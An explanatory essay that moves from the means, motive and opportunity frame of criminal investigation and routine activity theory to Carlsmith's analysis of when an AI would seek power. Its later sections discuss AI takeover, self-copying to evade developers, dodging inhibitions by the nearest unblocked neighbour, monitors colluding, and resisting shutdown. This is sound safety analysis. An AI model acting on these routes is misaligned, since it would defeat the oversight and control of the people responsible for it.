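# Means, Motive and Opportunity as a Frame for AI Power-Seeking

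## Means, motive and opportunity in criminal investigation

Means, motive and opportunity are what investigators look for in a suspect. Means is the ability to commit the act, including any tools or knowledge it takes. Motive is a reason to commit it, such as money or revenge. Opportunity is a chance to commit it, usually by being in the right place at the right time. Detectives use the three to narrow a list of suspects, and prosecutors use them to organise a case for a jury. Psychology and criminology have similar schemes, and so does research on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system would try to gain power that its designers never meant it to have.

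### A theft from a safe

Suppose someone takes £4,000 from an office safe between six and eight on a Friday evening. The safe has no marks on it, so the thief must have used the combination. The police first consider three people. The bookkeeper knows the combination and has large debts, but she spent the evening on a flight to Lisbon, so she had no opportunity. The cleaner was in the building until nine and is behind with his rent, but nobody gave him the combination, so he lacked the means. The owner knows the combination and was at her desk all evening, but the money was hers and uninsured, so she had no motive.

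That clears everyone on the list, so the police look further and come to the office manager, who knows the combination, worked late that Friday and owes money to an impatient lender. He has means, motive and opportunity, but he is innocent. A former employee, who had kept her key and remembered the combination, let herself in at seven while he was on the telephone upstairs.

The eliminations work because means, motive and opportunity are all necessary for the theft, so anyone who lacked one of them did not take the money. But having all three does not prove guilt, as the office manager's case shows, because other people may have them too. The probability of guilt depends on how many others do. If exactly five people had all three, if the thief is certainly among them, and if nothing else distinguishes them, then each has a one in five chance of being the thief, which is too low for a court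 to convict.

The eliminations also differ in how firm they are. An airline's records more or less settle where the bookkeeper was, though not whether she had an accomplice. The cleaner's ignorance of the combination is harder to establish, since he might have seen it on a note under somebody's keyboard. The owner's lack of motive is the weakest ground for elimination, since she might have been hiding cash from a husband or a tax inspector. The English legal writer William Wills warned in *An Essay on the Principles of Circumstantial Evidence*, first published in 1838, that a person may have motives nobody else can guess.

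Wills also records a real case like the office manager's. A man travelling to London at about three in the morning overtook a stranger on a pony who was driving two oxen. The stranger, who had stolen the oxen and had pursuers close behind him, offered the man five shillings to take them the rest of the way and promised to meet him at Westminster Bridge. The owner's son caught up with the hired man at Wandsworth. The man gave a false name to keep his situation from his friends, a jury convicted him, and his pardon arrived when he was about to be transported for life. Investigators could not have used means, motive and opportunity to distinguish him from the thief, because he had the oxen, he was on the road at the right hour, and the oxen were valuable.

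### Motive and intent

In everyday speech, "motive" and "intent" mean much the same thing, but criminal lawyers distinguish them. Intent is what a person means to do, and motive is why. The former employee intended to take the money and keep it. Her motive might have been to pay for a holiday or her mother's rent, but that makes no difference to whether she is a thief.

The leading Canadian authority is Lewis v R, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1979. James Lewis had posted a parcel containing an electric kettle rigged with dynamite, and the bomb killed a young married couple. The prosecution said that the wife's father, Santa Tatlay, had hired him. Lewis admitted posting the parcel but said that Tatlay had tricked him and that he did not know what was in it. The jury convicted both men. Lewis appealed on the ground that the trial judge had not instructed the jury about motive,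 and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the appeal.

Justice Dickson, who wrote the judgment, defined intent as the exercise of free will to use certain means towards a certain result, and motive as "that which precedes and induces the exercise of the will". He held that motive is not part of the crime, so the prosecution does not have to prove one, and a court may convict a person who had none. Evidence of motive is still always relevant and therefore admissible. A proven motive can help establish who did the act and whether they did it on purpose, especially when the evidence is purely circumstantial, meaning that the jury has to infer guilt from surrounding facts because no witness saw the crime. A proven absence of motive counts in the accused's favour. How much a judge needs to tell the jury about motive depends on the case.

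A failure to prove a motive is different from proof that there was none. The Ontario Court of Appeal relied on this part of Lewis in R v Hassanzada (2016), quoted in *How have the authorities treated the absence of evidence of proof* by the legal-research company Alexi. In the office theft, the detectives' failure to discover why the former employee would want £4,000 does nothing to clear her. The owner, however, can point to the fact that the money was already hers as evidence that she had no motive.

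A judge who confuses motive with intent can reach the wrong verdict, as the Supreme Court of Canada found in *R. v. Hamilton* (2005). René Hamilton had sent e-mails to more than 300 people advertising, among other files, software for generating valid credit card numbers. The trial judge found that he knew it was illegal to use such numbers, but acquitted him of counselling fraud, explaining that "[h]is motivation was monetary". Six of the nine Supreme Court judges held that this was an error of law and ordered a new trial on that count. They reasoned that wanting a quick profit was Hamilton's motive, and that he could have had this motive and still intended his customers to commit fraud. The other three thought the trial judge had acquitted him because he understood so little of the consequences. To show why the distinction matters, the majority borrowed an example from an earlier case, that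 the owner of a stolen car is not comforted by the thief's plan to sell it and buy food for a food bank.

The example also partly explains why motive is not an element of most offences. The owner has lost the car whatever the thief's reasons were, and a rule that excused thieves with good reasons would not protect anyone's car. Wills gave another reason, which is that no one can see into another person's mind, so human law has to deal with actions. A legislature can still make motive an element of an offence, as some have done with hate crimes.

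### What the three are worth as evidence

Judges elsewhere in the common-law world give juries similar advice. Under the model direction in Queensland Courts' *Motive* (2017), motive is immaterial to criminal responsibility. Its presence can make an otherwise inexplicable act explicable, but motive "without any more" cannot support a verdict of guilty. Wills thought that facts that merely seem to supply a motive deserve no weight by themselves, because almost everyone would profit from some crime, but that they gain weight once they connect with things the suspect said or did.

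Canadian courts treat opportunity in much the same way. They admit evidence that the accused was near the scene at about the right time, because presence is a step towards proving participation, but they do not regard it as enough to prove guilt. In *R. v. Yebes* (1987) the Supreme Court of Canada held that when the case against the accused is mainly evidence of opportunity, guilt is not the only rational inference unless nobody else had the opportunity. If there is other incriminating evidence, the opportunity may not need to be exclusive. In the example of the five suspects, exclusive opportunity would reduce the number to one. As for means, Wills wrote that the case against someone found with stolen goods is stronger if that person also had housebreaking tools, or was seen near the spot at the time of the theft.

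The triad is therefore a tool of investigation and argument, and no court requires a prosecutor to establish all three elements. The Supreme Court of Canada's registry summarises a recent Canadian prosecution for a large payroll fraud in which the Crown alleged no specific motive against the accused, a former director of finance at a not-for-profit organisation. The trial judge told the jurors that they could infer a motive if they found that she had taken the money, which reverses the usual inference from motive to act. They convicted her, and the issue on appeal was whether the instruction was proper.

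The origin of the three-part formula is unclear, but its elements are ancient. In *Institutio Oratoria*, written in the first century AD, the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian advised advocates to consider in turn whether the accused intended the crime, was in a position to commit it, and actually did. The second question covered place and occasion, such as whether a theft happened somewhere secluded or busy, by day or by night. Quintilian held that the prosecution's case failed if it could not deal with this question satisfactorily, so he treated being in a position to commit the crime as a necessary condition. But he did not give means a separate heading. Wills has sections on "motives to crime" and on "preparations and opportunity", among many others, and does not single out a triad either.

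### The triad outside detection

The best-known use of the triad outside criminal investigation is in public health. In *The behaviour change wheel*, Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) reviewed nineteen frameworks for designing behaviour-change programmes, such as those that get smokers to quit or doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics. They found that none covered the whole range of possible interventions, so they built a new one around a model called COM-B, which stands for capability, opportunity, motivation and behaviour. Capability is a person's physical and psychological capacity for the activity, including knowledge and skill. Opportunity is everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. Motivation is all the brain processes that energise and direct behaviour, including habit and emotion as well as deliberate choice.

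A designer uses the model to identify which component is preventing the behaviour. A doctor who prescribes too many antibiotics may be unable to tell which infections need them, may have no quick test available, or may prescribe them out of habit. Training would help with the first problem but not the second. Researchers still use the model this way. *WeChat-Delivered Mobile Medical Nutrition Therapy Intervention in Gestational Diabetes Mellitus*, a randomised trial of dietary treatment by mobile phone, took COM-B as its starting point for identifying what kept patients from the target behaviour.

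Michie and colleagues do credit criminal law as one of two sources for the model, alongside a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists in the United States. They cite a principle of US criminal law, "dating back many centuries", under which a prosecutor must show means, opportunity and motive to prove guilt. In fact, American courts, like Canadian ones, do not generally require proof of motive, and the United States dates only from 1776. The error does limited harm because the 1991 meeting had arrived at a similar list independently. But it weakens the paper's argument that agreement between two such different traditions lends confidence to the model.

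COM-B also differs from the detective's triad. Investigators usually count a crowbar as means, but COM-B would treat access to one as an opportunity, because it defines capability as something within the person. In COM-B, opportunity and capability can each influence motivation, so an open safe may tempt someone who had never thought of stealing. The 1991 theorists required a *strong intention* to act rather than just a motive, along with the necessary skills and no environmental constraint that makes the act impossible. They held these conditions to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. According to *Ethical preparedness in health research and care*, the motivation to do the thing must exceed the motivation to do other things. The office manager did not meet that condition, because his reasons not to steal were stronger than his reason to steal.

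### Past acts and future ones

A detective starts from a crime that has already happened and has to find out which of a finite number of candidates committed it. Someone forecasting a crime has no such starting point. Twenty employees may know the combination to a safe, sometimes work late and could use the money, yet years may pass without any of them touching the safe. Quintilian gave defence advocates the same argument, that everyone is liable to fear, hatred and hope, and a great many people feel them without committing crimes. A forecaster therefore needs to know how strong a person's motive is against their other motives, and how good the chance looks to them. The forecaster also can't infer the motive from the act, as the payroll jury could, because there is no act yet.

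The logic of elimination does carry over. If an act requires means, motive and opportunity, removing any one of them prevents it. A business owner who changes the lock combination after each resignation doesn't need to know which former employee is tempted. Routine activity theory in criminology builds on a related idea, explaining crime rates mainly by opportunity.

Questions about AI power-seeking are forecasting questions of this sort. The term refers to an AI system gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from human control, for instance by copying itself to computers its developers cannot reach. Much of the concern rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for a very wide range of goals, so agents with different goals may all seek it. A system that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to sell shoes could both do more with extra computing power,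 and neither could do anything once switched off. If the claim is right, a motive for seeking power would be about as common among capable AI systems as a use for £4,000 is among office workers, and the motive alone would not be enough to predict what any one system will do. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay "When should we worry about AI power-seeking?" tries to spell out what else would have to be true.

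## Routine activity theory and the study of opportunity

In the 1960s, crime in the United States rose steeply while the conditions usually blamed for it were improving. Unemployment fell, and the number of city residents below the official poverty line dropped from 11.3 million in 1959 to 8.3 million in 1967. Yet between 1960 and 1975, the reported robbery rate rose by 263% and the reported burglary rate by 200%. A presidential commission on violence noted this puzzle in 1969. The sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed an explanation in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), the paper that founded routine activity theory.

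The theory covers crimes in which an offender takes or damages a person or object through direct contact. Such a crime normally needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. A guardian is any person or thing whose presence makes the offence less likely.

In routine activity theory, crime can rise even if no more people are inclined to commit it. Suppose a would-be burglar passes forty houses, and four are empty. If eight are empty ten years later, he has twice as many targets, though he is no more inclined to steal.

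### Emptier houses and lighter televisions

Cohen and Felson argued that something like this had happened across the country. They used "routine activities" to mean the things people regularly do to work, study, shop and enjoy themselves, and after the war Americans did more of them away from home. Between 1960 and 1970 the proportion of married women in the labour force rose by 31%, and the proportion of people heading a household with no relatives in it rose by 34%. The share of homes empty at eight in the morning grew by almost half between 1960 and 1971. Those homes also held more that a thief could carry. The lightest television on sale weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970.

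Their main test used a "household activity ratio": the number of married women who had jobs and lived with their husbands, plus the number of households without a married couple, divided by the total number of households. A high ratio meant that many homes were likely to be empty for part of the day or to contain an extra set of the goods that thieves want. They compared the ratio with official rates of homicide, rape, aggravated assault, robbery and burglary for each year from 1947 to 1974, and found a positive and statistically significant relation for all five. The relation held after they controlled for unemployment and the share of the population aged 15 to 24.

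Twenty-eight annual figures for one country are thin evidence, because many things changed steadily in postwar America. The same doubt applies to a later finding, reported in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), that the best predictor of the annual burglary rate is the weight of the smallest television sold that year. The timing of burglaries is more persuasive. Daytime burglaries of homes roughly doubled as a share of all burglaries between 1960 and 1975, as one would expect if burglary rose because more homes were empty during the day. A general decline in morals would not explain that shift.

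### One burglary

Felson and Clarke sum up what makes a target suitable in the acronym VIVA, for value, inertia, visibility and access. They judge all four from the offender's point of view. Value is what the thing is worth to him, so shoplifters take more copies of the latest pop CD than of a Beethoven CD at the same price. Inertia is weight, which matters less if the thing has wheels or a motor. Visibility is whether he can see it, and access is how easily he can get to it. Guardians are seldom police officers or security guards. A neighbour, a doorman or a colleague can be one, and most don't realise they are guarding anything.

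At two o'clock on a Tuesday afternoon, a young man who is short of money is walking home along the alley behind a terraced house. Through the kitchen window he sees a laptop next to a washing machine that cost about as much. He knows someone who will give him £300 for the laptop, and it fits under his coat. The garden gate and the back door are open. The couple who own the house are at work, and the retired man next door, who spends most afternoons in his garden, is at the dentist. The young man takes the laptop and leaves within three minutes.

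If the laptop had been in a drawer, the young man would probably have walked past, since he would not have taken the washing machine. If the neighbour's dental appointment had been on the Wednesday, the neighbour would have been tending his tomatoes, and that might well have been enough to deter the young man. Neither change would have reduced his need for money.

A detective trying to solve this burglary would look for someone with means, motive and opportunity. Routine activity theory explains why the burglary took place at that house on that afternoon and, over millions of houses, why the burglary rate was higher in 1974 than in 1947. It would not help her much in identifying the burglar, because half the people on the street may be short of money and so have a motive.

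The theory also splits the detective's "opportunity" into two elements, target and guardian. A householder can change either one separately, by putting the laptop away or by asking the neighbour to keep an eye on the house. Cohen and Felson treat means as part of the offender, who must have both the inclination to commit the crime and the ability to carry it out. Means also depends partly on the target, since inertia and access determine how much ability an offender needs. For example, a burglar needs tools and practice to get through a locked steel door, but not an unlocked one.

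### Taking motivation as given

The 1979 theory assumes that motivated offenders exist and does not explain where they come from. Critics who think the root causes of crime lie in poverty, upbringing or character therefore see opportunity as secondary. Felson and Clarke wrote their report, which the British Home Office published, as a direct answer to these critics. They point out that nobody can commit a crime without the physical opportunity, whereas many people from broken homes never offend and many from comfortable homes do. They conclude that opportunity, as a necessary condition of crime, has as good a claim as anything else to be a "root cause".

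This argument proves less than they want it to. Their own account also counts a likely offender among the minimal elements of a crime, so some inclination to offend is as necessary as a target. The theories about upbringing fail to identify a necessary condition for having that inclination, but this doesn't make the inclination itself less necessary.

Felson and Clarke are more convincing when they argue that opportunity creates some of the motivation. A shop that makes shoplifting easy has more of it, partly because each thief works more efficiently, but also because more customers try it. In the 1920s researchers gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, to lie about it and to steal coins, and only a few of the children resisted every temptation. In later experiments researchers scattered stamped, addressed letters in the street, and people who found them were less likely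 to post the ones with money inside. The letter experiments are better evidence because they compare finders who faced the temptation with finders who did not.

But if temptation can turn a passer-by into an offender, the theory cannot treat motivation as fixed and set it aside. The three elements affect one another, much as opportunity can influence motivation in the COM-B model of behaviour change. This amends the 1979 version and makes opportunity more important than Cohen and Felson had claimed.

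### Crime as a choice

The rational choice view of offending partly fills the gap by describing how an offender decides. It assumes that people commit crimes to benefit themselves in some way, even if they think about it only for a moment and know little about the risks. Felson and Clarke stress how specific these decisions are. A joyrider wants a car with good acceleration, a thief who sells parts may prefer an older model, and somebody who has missed the last bus takes whatever is easiest to start. To study these choices, researchers have driven burglars around and asked them why they would pick one house and not the next.

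The economist Gary Becker had already given the idea a mathematical form. According to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by spending his time and other resources on something else. Utility here is a measure of how much he values an outcome. The expected utility of the offence is

$$EU = pU(Y - f) + (1 - p)U(Y)$$

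where *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* is the income from the offence (including any thrill or satisfaction), *f* is the punishment converted into money, and *U* is the person's utility function.

Suppose the young man in the alley values money in direct proportion to its amount. He expects £300 for the laptop, has a 5% chance of conviction, and considers the likely punishment as bad as losing £4,000. His expected gain is 0.05 × (300 − 4,000) + 0.95 × 300, or £100. He steals the laptop if he could earn £60 by working that afternoon, but goes to work if he could earn £150. Doubling either the chance of conviction to 10% or the punishment to £8,000 turns the £100 gain into a £100 loss.

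On this view, people turn to crime because they stand to gain and lose different amounts from it than others do, and their basic motivation may be ordinary. Becker, like Cohen and Felson, therefore explains differences in crime without assuming that some people are more wicked than others. He also compares crime with other uses of the offender's time, which would explain why the office manager left the safe alone despite having means, motive and opportunity.

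The elements of routine activity theory fit the formula fairly well. A more valuable target raises *Y*. A guardian corresponds less well to a higher *p*, because *p* is the probability of conviction and the retired man in his garden mostly prevents crimes before they happen. Felson and Clarke think the usual offender worries more about someone stopping him on the spot than about eventual punishment. To capture that, the formula would need a separate probability that the offender fails and gets nothing.

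Their observation also bears on the old judicial view that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Becker cites estimates from US state data on seven serious crimes that mostly support this view. In his framework, this implies that offenders like risk. A 10% chance of losing £4,000 and a 5% chance of losing £8,000 cost the same on average, but the second is the bigger gamble, so a person who enjoys gambling minds it less. Felson and Clarke don't need to assume that offenders like risk. Their offender attends to what is immediate and neglects what is remote, so he hardly registers the difference between two years in prison and four. Their explanation seems more natural, though the same crime figures would fit either.

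### Hot days

Crime tends to rise with temperature, and researchers have two main explanations. *Predictive Extrinsic Factors in Multiple Victim Shootings* presents both and applies them to violence. Heat may affect motivation by making people irritable and so more aggressive, or it may increase opportunity by bringing people outdoors, where offenders meet targets.

Thomas, Jeong and Wolff (2025), in *Testing Routine Activity Theory*, tried to measure the second effect directly. They assembled daily records of crime, weather and outdoor activity in New York City from 2015 to 2019 and used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relation between two variables operates through a third. Changes in outdoor activity accounted for a statistically significant but modest share of the relation between temperature and homicides, shootings, assaults, larceny and public consumption violations.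 The share was similar for violent and non-violent crimes, which favours routine activity theory because bad temper would explain violent crimes better than non-violent ones.

In *Understanding the Link between Temperature and Crime*, François Cohen and Gonzalez (2024) estimated a similar effect in Mexico using millions of administrative records, victim surveys and daily weather data. They attribute 28% of heat-induced crimes to changes in drinking and in how people spend their weekends. Drinking makes people easier to rob but also more likely to fight, so opportunity does not explain all of the 28%. The remaining 72% may not all be due to irritability either, because no one can measure every way a hot day changes people's movements.

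### Whether blocked crimes move elsewhere

A more practical test is to remove an opportunity and see what offenders do next. Situational crime prevention is the practice of doing this systematically, for one specific kind of crime at a time. Felson and Clarke list sixteen techniques with four aims:

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering locks, entryphones |
| Increase the risk | Street lighting, baggage screening |
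| Reduce the reward | Removable car radios, ink tags on clothes |
| Remove excuses | Roadside speed displays, litter bins |

The first three aims correspond to the kinds of costs and benefits Becker describes. Removing excuses appeals to conscience, and fits his formula only if guilt counts as a negative part of *Y*.

The standard objection to reducing opportunities for crime is that offenders will simply go elsewhere. In *Situational crime prevention*, Clarke (1980) wrote that many people believed physical measures merely suppress an impulse to offend, which then comes out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. Criminologists call this displacement, and it can involve a change of place, time, target, method or type of crime. Much later, Clarke explained that the debate mattered because reducing opportunity should reduce crime if opportunity causes it, but should just move crime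 if opportunity only determines when and where it happens.

The evidence Felson and Clarke present is mostly against wholesale displacement. The most comprehensive review they cite, for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, covered 55 studies. Researchers found no displacement in 22 of them and some in the other 33, but never enough to cancel out the crimes prevented. These counts probably understate displacement, because researchers may miss a thief who moves to another town or takes up cheque fraud. Displacement does happen when the alternative is easy. After British manufacturers began fitting steering locks to new cars in 1971, thieves stole more of the older cars without them.

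Motorcycle theft in Germany shows how much the answer can depend on the period studied. In 1980 the authorities introduced on-the-spot fines for riding without a helmet, so a thief who had no helmet risked attracting attention at once.

| Thefts in Germany | 1980 | 1983 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles | 153,153 | 118,550 | 54,208 |
| Cars | 64,131 | 82,211 | 70,245 |
| Bicycles | 358,865 | 415,398 | 301,890 |

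In 1983 the increase in car and bicycle thefts was larger than the fall in motorcycle thefts, so the thieves could all have switched vehicles. By 1986 switching could no longer explain most of the fall. There were about 99,000 fewer motorcycle thefts than in 1980, but only about 6,000 more car thefts, and bicycle thefts had fallen too.

Felson and Clarke also use figures on suicide, because people generally think of it as an act with a very strong motive. Household gas in England and Wales used to contain carbon monoxide, and in 1958 it accounted for 2,637 of 5,298 suicides. By 1975 natural gas, which contains none, had replaced it in most of the country. There were 23 suicides by gas that year and 3,693 in all. Suicides by other methods had risen by about 1,000, so some people may have switched methods. Even if that explains the whole rise, it offsets less than half of the fall in suicides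 by gas.

Crime prevention sometimes spreads to places that nobody has protected. The University of Surrey installed a security camera to watch its car parks, and thefts and vandalism fell from 138 in the year before to 65 in the year after. They fell just as much in the one car park where buildings obstructed the camera's view. Felson and Clarke suggest that potential offenders knew about the camera but not about its blind spot. They expect such benefits to fade as people learn the true risks, and give the example of the breathalyser. It initially reduced drunken driving by more than the actual chance of being caught warranted, but drunken driving began to rise again once drivers discovered how seldom the police stopped anyone.

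## Carlsmith's account of when an AI would seek power

Becker's offender steals if he expects to gain more from it than from spending the same time on honest work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on AI power-seeking centres on a similar comparison. The essay is part of a series on how people could build and use superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than humans at every kind of thinking, without losing control of it. In November 2025, Carlsmith announced that he was leaving the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

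Carlsmith calls an AI's behaviour rogue when it seeks or keeps power in problematic ways that its designers did not intend. He counts survival and protection from changes to its goals as forms of power. Writers on AI risk have often argued straight from instrumental convergence to the conclusion that a capable AI will go rogue. Carlsmith now thinks this argument is too loose, and that he was somewhat guilty of it himself in a 2021 report. An AI may have one reason to seek power and several better reasons not to. He therefore sets out three sets of prerequisites for rogue behaviour, concerning the AI's agency, motivations and incentives.

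### Agency and motivation

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of increasing its sales over the next five years. The AI would be harder to interfere with if it secretly copied itself to servers that nobody monitors. To go rogue in this way, it must first be able to search for plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out. Carlsmith calls these criteria motivations. Its planning must also drive its behaviour, since a language model can write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words for their effect on the world. It must stick to its plan long enough to complete it. Finally, it must consider rogue plans, which requires knowing enough about the world to see how it could get power and what it could do with it.

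An AI that never considers a rogue plan might be like an honest accountant who never thinks of embezzling and would reject the idea if she did. Or it might be like a man with no conscience who hasn't noticed how profitable it would be to rob his elderly neighbour. Carlsmith worries more about relying on an AI of the second kind, because people would then be safe only while a very intelligent system kept making mistakes by its own standards.

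The list of motivation prerequisites is shorter. The AI must care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, though this need not be its ultimate goal. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains nothing by breaking into extra computers if the break-in takes an hour.

Carlsmith expects AI companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a good assistant or employee would meet them. He is less sure that these systems will have a long time horizon, since many useful tasks are short and few customers want an AI that maximises their profits for all time. But an AI could develop one by accident, for instance if its designers train it to be harmless and it interprets this as preventing harm in the distant future.

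### Whether going rogue is worth it

The incentive prerequisites require that going rogue make sense to the AI overall. Carlsmith treats this as a choice between the AI's best rogue option and its best non-rogue option, and illustrates it with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million. If she succeeded, she would have to move abroad and live under a false name.

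Her decision depends on four factors besides the odds. Her *satisfaction* is how much she likes the life she would have if she kept doing her job. Her *ambition* is how much she wants $10 million to spend as a fugitive, which may be much less than she would want it at home. Her *inhibition* is how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it, such as lying and stealing. Her *failure aversion* is how much she dislikes the ways the attempt could go wrong, which range from a hack that fails unnoticed to arrest.

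Carlsmith gives no formula. He does not assume that an AI reasons strictly in expected values or has a consistent utility function, only that it gives more weight to likelier results. In an earlier version of the framework, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he did assume something close to expected-value reasoning, and he listed the probability of success as a fifth factor. The following formula is a reconstruction on that basis. The AI goes rogue if

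$$p(A - I) - (1 - p)F > S$$

where *p* is its estimate of the probability of success, *A* is ambition, *I* is inhibition, *F* is failure aversion and *S* is satisfaction, all on a single scale. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | *p* | *A* | *I* | *F* | *S* | Left side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 15 | 24 | Rogue |
| Lower chance of success | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 15 | 10 | Non-rogue |
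| Stronger inhibition | 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 15 | 12 | Non-rogue |
| Greater satisfaction | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 25 | 24 | Non-rogue |

If the other values stay as they were in the starting case, the AI goes rogue only if its chance of success is above about 54%. For the employee, who has an even chance of success, the condition simplifies to *A* > *I* + *F* + 2*S*, so the money has to be worth more to her than her scruples, her fear of failure and twice the value of her present life combined.

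The formula counts *I* only when the attempt succeeds, but the employee will have lied whether or not she gets the money, so *F* has to include her dislike of having lied for nothing. The formula also has no natural place for an absolute rule, such as never lying. And it treats *S* as fixed, although an AI that stays obedient may have reason to fear that humans will shut it down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) includes that risk in a model of an AI whose goals conflict with ours. In that model, a sufficiently far-sighted AI chooses confrontation, because the more it cares about the future, the more it loses by being shut down.

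### Options and motivations

Carlsmith calls changing what an AI can do *option control* and changing what it wants *motivation control*. An AI's options depend on its capabilities, its environment and its picture of both. Most terms in the formula can be changed in either way:

| Term | Option control | Motivation control |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Improve security and monitoring | |
| *A* | Arrange for success to bring less power | Make the AI less interested in power |
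| *I* | Leave only routes to power that involve things it dislikes doing | Strengthen its dislike of lying, stealing and so on |
| *F* | Make failure worse for it | Make it mind failure more |
| *S* | Offer it something better for cooperating | Make it happier with what it has |

For both ethical and prudential reasons, Carlsmith is wary of making the outcome of failed power-seeking worse for an AI, which could amount to threatening it with punishment.

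Carlsmith thinks people who work on AI safety have concentrated too much on two extremes: an AI so well motivated that people could trust it with any amount of power, and security so good that the AI's motivations do not matter. We limit crime among humans without trusting our neighbours with unlimited power or making robbery impossible. We make crime difficult and teach our children that it is wrong, and Carlsmith remarks that "both aspects play a role in determining the crime rates".

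Two partial measures can be enough together when neither is enough alone. In the starting case, better monitoring that lowers *p* from 0.6 to 0.56 reduces the left side to 18.4, and training that raises *I* from 20 to 28 reduces it to 19.2. Both values are still above *S*, which is 15, so the AI goes rogue if only one measure is used. Using both reduces the left side to 13.9, and the AI does not go rogue.

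### When takeover is easy

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for expecting an AI takeover depend on imagining an AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an advantage big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger version, in which the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways.

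If takeover is easy, *p* is close to 1 and failure aversion hardly matters. At *p* = 0.99, an *F* of 60 subtracts only 0.6. If there are many paths, inhibition hardly matters either, because the AI can choose a path that it doesn't mind taking. Suppose its designers have given it a strong aversion to lying. That may stop it if the only way to take over is to lie to its operators. If there are a thousand ways, it may find one that involves no lies, or only lies that don't count as lies under its own internal definition. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. The condition for going rogue is then just

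$$A > S$$

*S* was 15 in the starting case, so an ambition of 16 would now be enough. Better monitoring no longer helps unless it makes takeover difficult again.

Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made one paperclip shows that an AI needs little ambition to seek power. Suppose the AI cares only about whether the paperclip exists and is already 99.9% sure that it does. If takeover is certain to succeed, has no downsides, and would let the AI check until it was 100% sure, it takes over. But if there is a 1% chance that humans will defeat it and destroy the paperclip, attempting takeover lowers the probability that the paperclip exists to about 99%, so the AI does better not to try.

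Even in the easy case, *A* may not exceed *S*. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith points out that someone who would like to rule a flourishing kingdom may not want to if the only way to take power would turn the kingdom into a nuclear wasteland. An AI may also care about things that its non-rogue option provides and takeover does not, like a person who would rather spend the week with his family than leave on a month-long campaign of conquest. The AI might also still have inhibitions. If designers could reliably instil a broad one, such as "don't do anything we wouldn't locally approve of", Carlsmith thinks it could block most of the paths to takeover at once.

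### Global vulnerability

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage, especially if AI improves very fast. But he thinks people may well be able to avoid this, because other AIs that are only somewhat weaker would already exist. Some would help guard and monitor the new one, and others would work for rival companies.

But people would then depend on those other AIs. Carlsmith defines a *global vulnerability condition* as one in which humanity keeps its power only because it successfully restricts what its AIs can do, because the AIs don't choose to seek power when they have a real chance of getting it, or both. The extreme case is a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage. In milder cases, an AI monitoring another might approve behaviour it should report, or several AIs might go rogue separately. Carlsmith thinks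 AI development leads to some such condition by default.

AIs will not necessarily attack people who are vulnerable to them. Ordinary training might leave an AI uninterested in a 1% chance of world domination that required a lot of lying, stealing and murder. A takeover by several AIs is also harder to explain than a takeover by one. The AIs would have to coordinate despite any monitoring of their communications, and they might have to share what they gained, which would lower *A* for each of them. They would also have to prefer this alliance to one that included humans. Carlsmith compares this to asking why a large group of psychopaths doesn't get together to steal the belongings of a particular man called Bob. Law and ethics are only part of the answer, because the psychopaths would also have to agree on Bob as the target, organise themselves and divide up his belongings.

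### From useful to pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading arguments for instrumental convergence prove too little to support fears of catastrophe. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

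Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which a simple case illustrates. An agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states. If we assign four different rewards to these four outcomes in every possible order, shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the orders. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour staying switched on.

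Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also doubts that we can learn much about how an agent will turn out by counting reward functions. A person who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of ranking these outcomes put a crime first, but it isn't just luck that a decent person's ranking doesn't. Thorstad then imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents will tend to go there, so either the danger has an easy remedy or the counting is a poor guide to behaviour.

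Carlsmith can accept much of this. In his 2024 post, he repeats an argument he heard from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that although most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, this is no reason to expect a particular car not to work. In the comments, he conceded that he knew of no "very clean argument" for expecting problematic power-seeking from AIs that cannot take over easily, only a list of challenges that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. For AIs that can take over easily, he replies that very weak instrumental convergence is enough, because *A* only has to exceed *S*.

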